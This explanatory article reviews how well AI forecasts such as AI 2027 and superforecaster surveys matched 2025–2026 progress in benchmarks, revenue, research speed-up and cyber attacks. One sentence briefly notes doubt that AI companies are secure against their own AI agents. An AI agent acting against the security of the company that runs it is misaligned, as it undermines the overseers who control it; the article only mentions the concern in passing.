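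In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the rise came from a change of method, because the project dropped its oldest predictions. One of its worst misses was among them, a prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%.

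The authors also scored low, at 17%, on their prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research. One of them explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in the first place. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the authors were comparing one of their own estimates with another.

AI 2027 also got some events wrong. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together by the middle of 2026, but its authors found no sign that this had happened. The scenario's fictional AI company, OpenBrain, is also secure against well-resourced criminal groups by then. The authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was that secure, because neither was yet safe from its own AI agents.

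At 65% to 90% of the pace the story predicted, events are running behind it, but the gap is fairly small over short periods. Something the story places a year after publication would arrive one to six months late. If the pace held, the superintelligence it places in December 2027 would arrive about four to 17 months late, and the widespread autonomous cyber attacks it places in February 2027 would arrive between April 2027 and early 2028. At the slow end of that range, the NCSC would still have been right to call fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027".

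It is also debatable how far the scenario was a forecast. Its co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo expected slower progress. He moved his estimate again at the end of 2025, to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Progress over the next few months was faster than that revision implied, and by the summer the group had shortened its forecasts slightly. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate programming in mid-2027.

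### Too slow and too fast

In December 2024 the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that checks such claims, marks his prediction false. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, but mathematicians have yet to validate it, and confirmation could take years. If the solution holds up, McLau's forecast was about nine months too early and the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

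McLau's 60% still scores 0.36, which is worse than a coin toss. But Todd gave such a solution only a 7% chance by December 2027, and he will score 0.86 if the proof stands. Elon Musk, one of the most enthusiastic forecasters, was further off. He predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the same post rates mostly false.

The experts' errors predate this panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament and finds that language models did much better than expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had underestimated them the most. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters still matched the specialists for accuracy over all 38 settled questions, and that both groups had expected too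 much of climate technology. Their low forecasts for AI were therefore not simply the result of caution about every technology.

Todd has a good explanation for why forecasts, including his own, underestimated progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he and others often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how percentages grow on a steady trend, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who overlooks this may expect a model at 10% to reach only 12% next.

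Forecasters who expected fast progress mostly extended the newer trend, which was about right. They then added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. That speed-up is hard to measure, and it was one of the predictions in *AI 2027* that ran well behind schedule.

Superforecasters have since moved towards expecting faster AI progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimate of how much AI will have changed society by 2040 by about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

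### Test scores and the world outside

The division between experts who expected slow progress and enthusiasts who expected fast progress fits benchmark scores well, but it is less informative about real-world effects. Nearly everybody underestimated revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annualised rate of about $65 billion.

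Other effects came more slowly. *AI 2027* made its largest numerical error in forecasting how much the public would care about AI, and the 421 enthusiasts had expected three times as much concern as pollsters found. Most forecasters had predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

Even AI's effect on programmers' productivity is in dispute. Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring that AI made them about four times as productive. METR's study of other programmers found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. An earlier METR trial, using early 2025 tools, found that programmers took longer when they could use AI.

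In hacking, too, test scores and real-world incidents have so far pointed in opposite directions. Models beat the enthusiasts' forecast for 2025 on Cybench by 20 percentage points, but the number of nationally significant incidents counted by Britain's NCSC fell by more than half in the year to August 2026.
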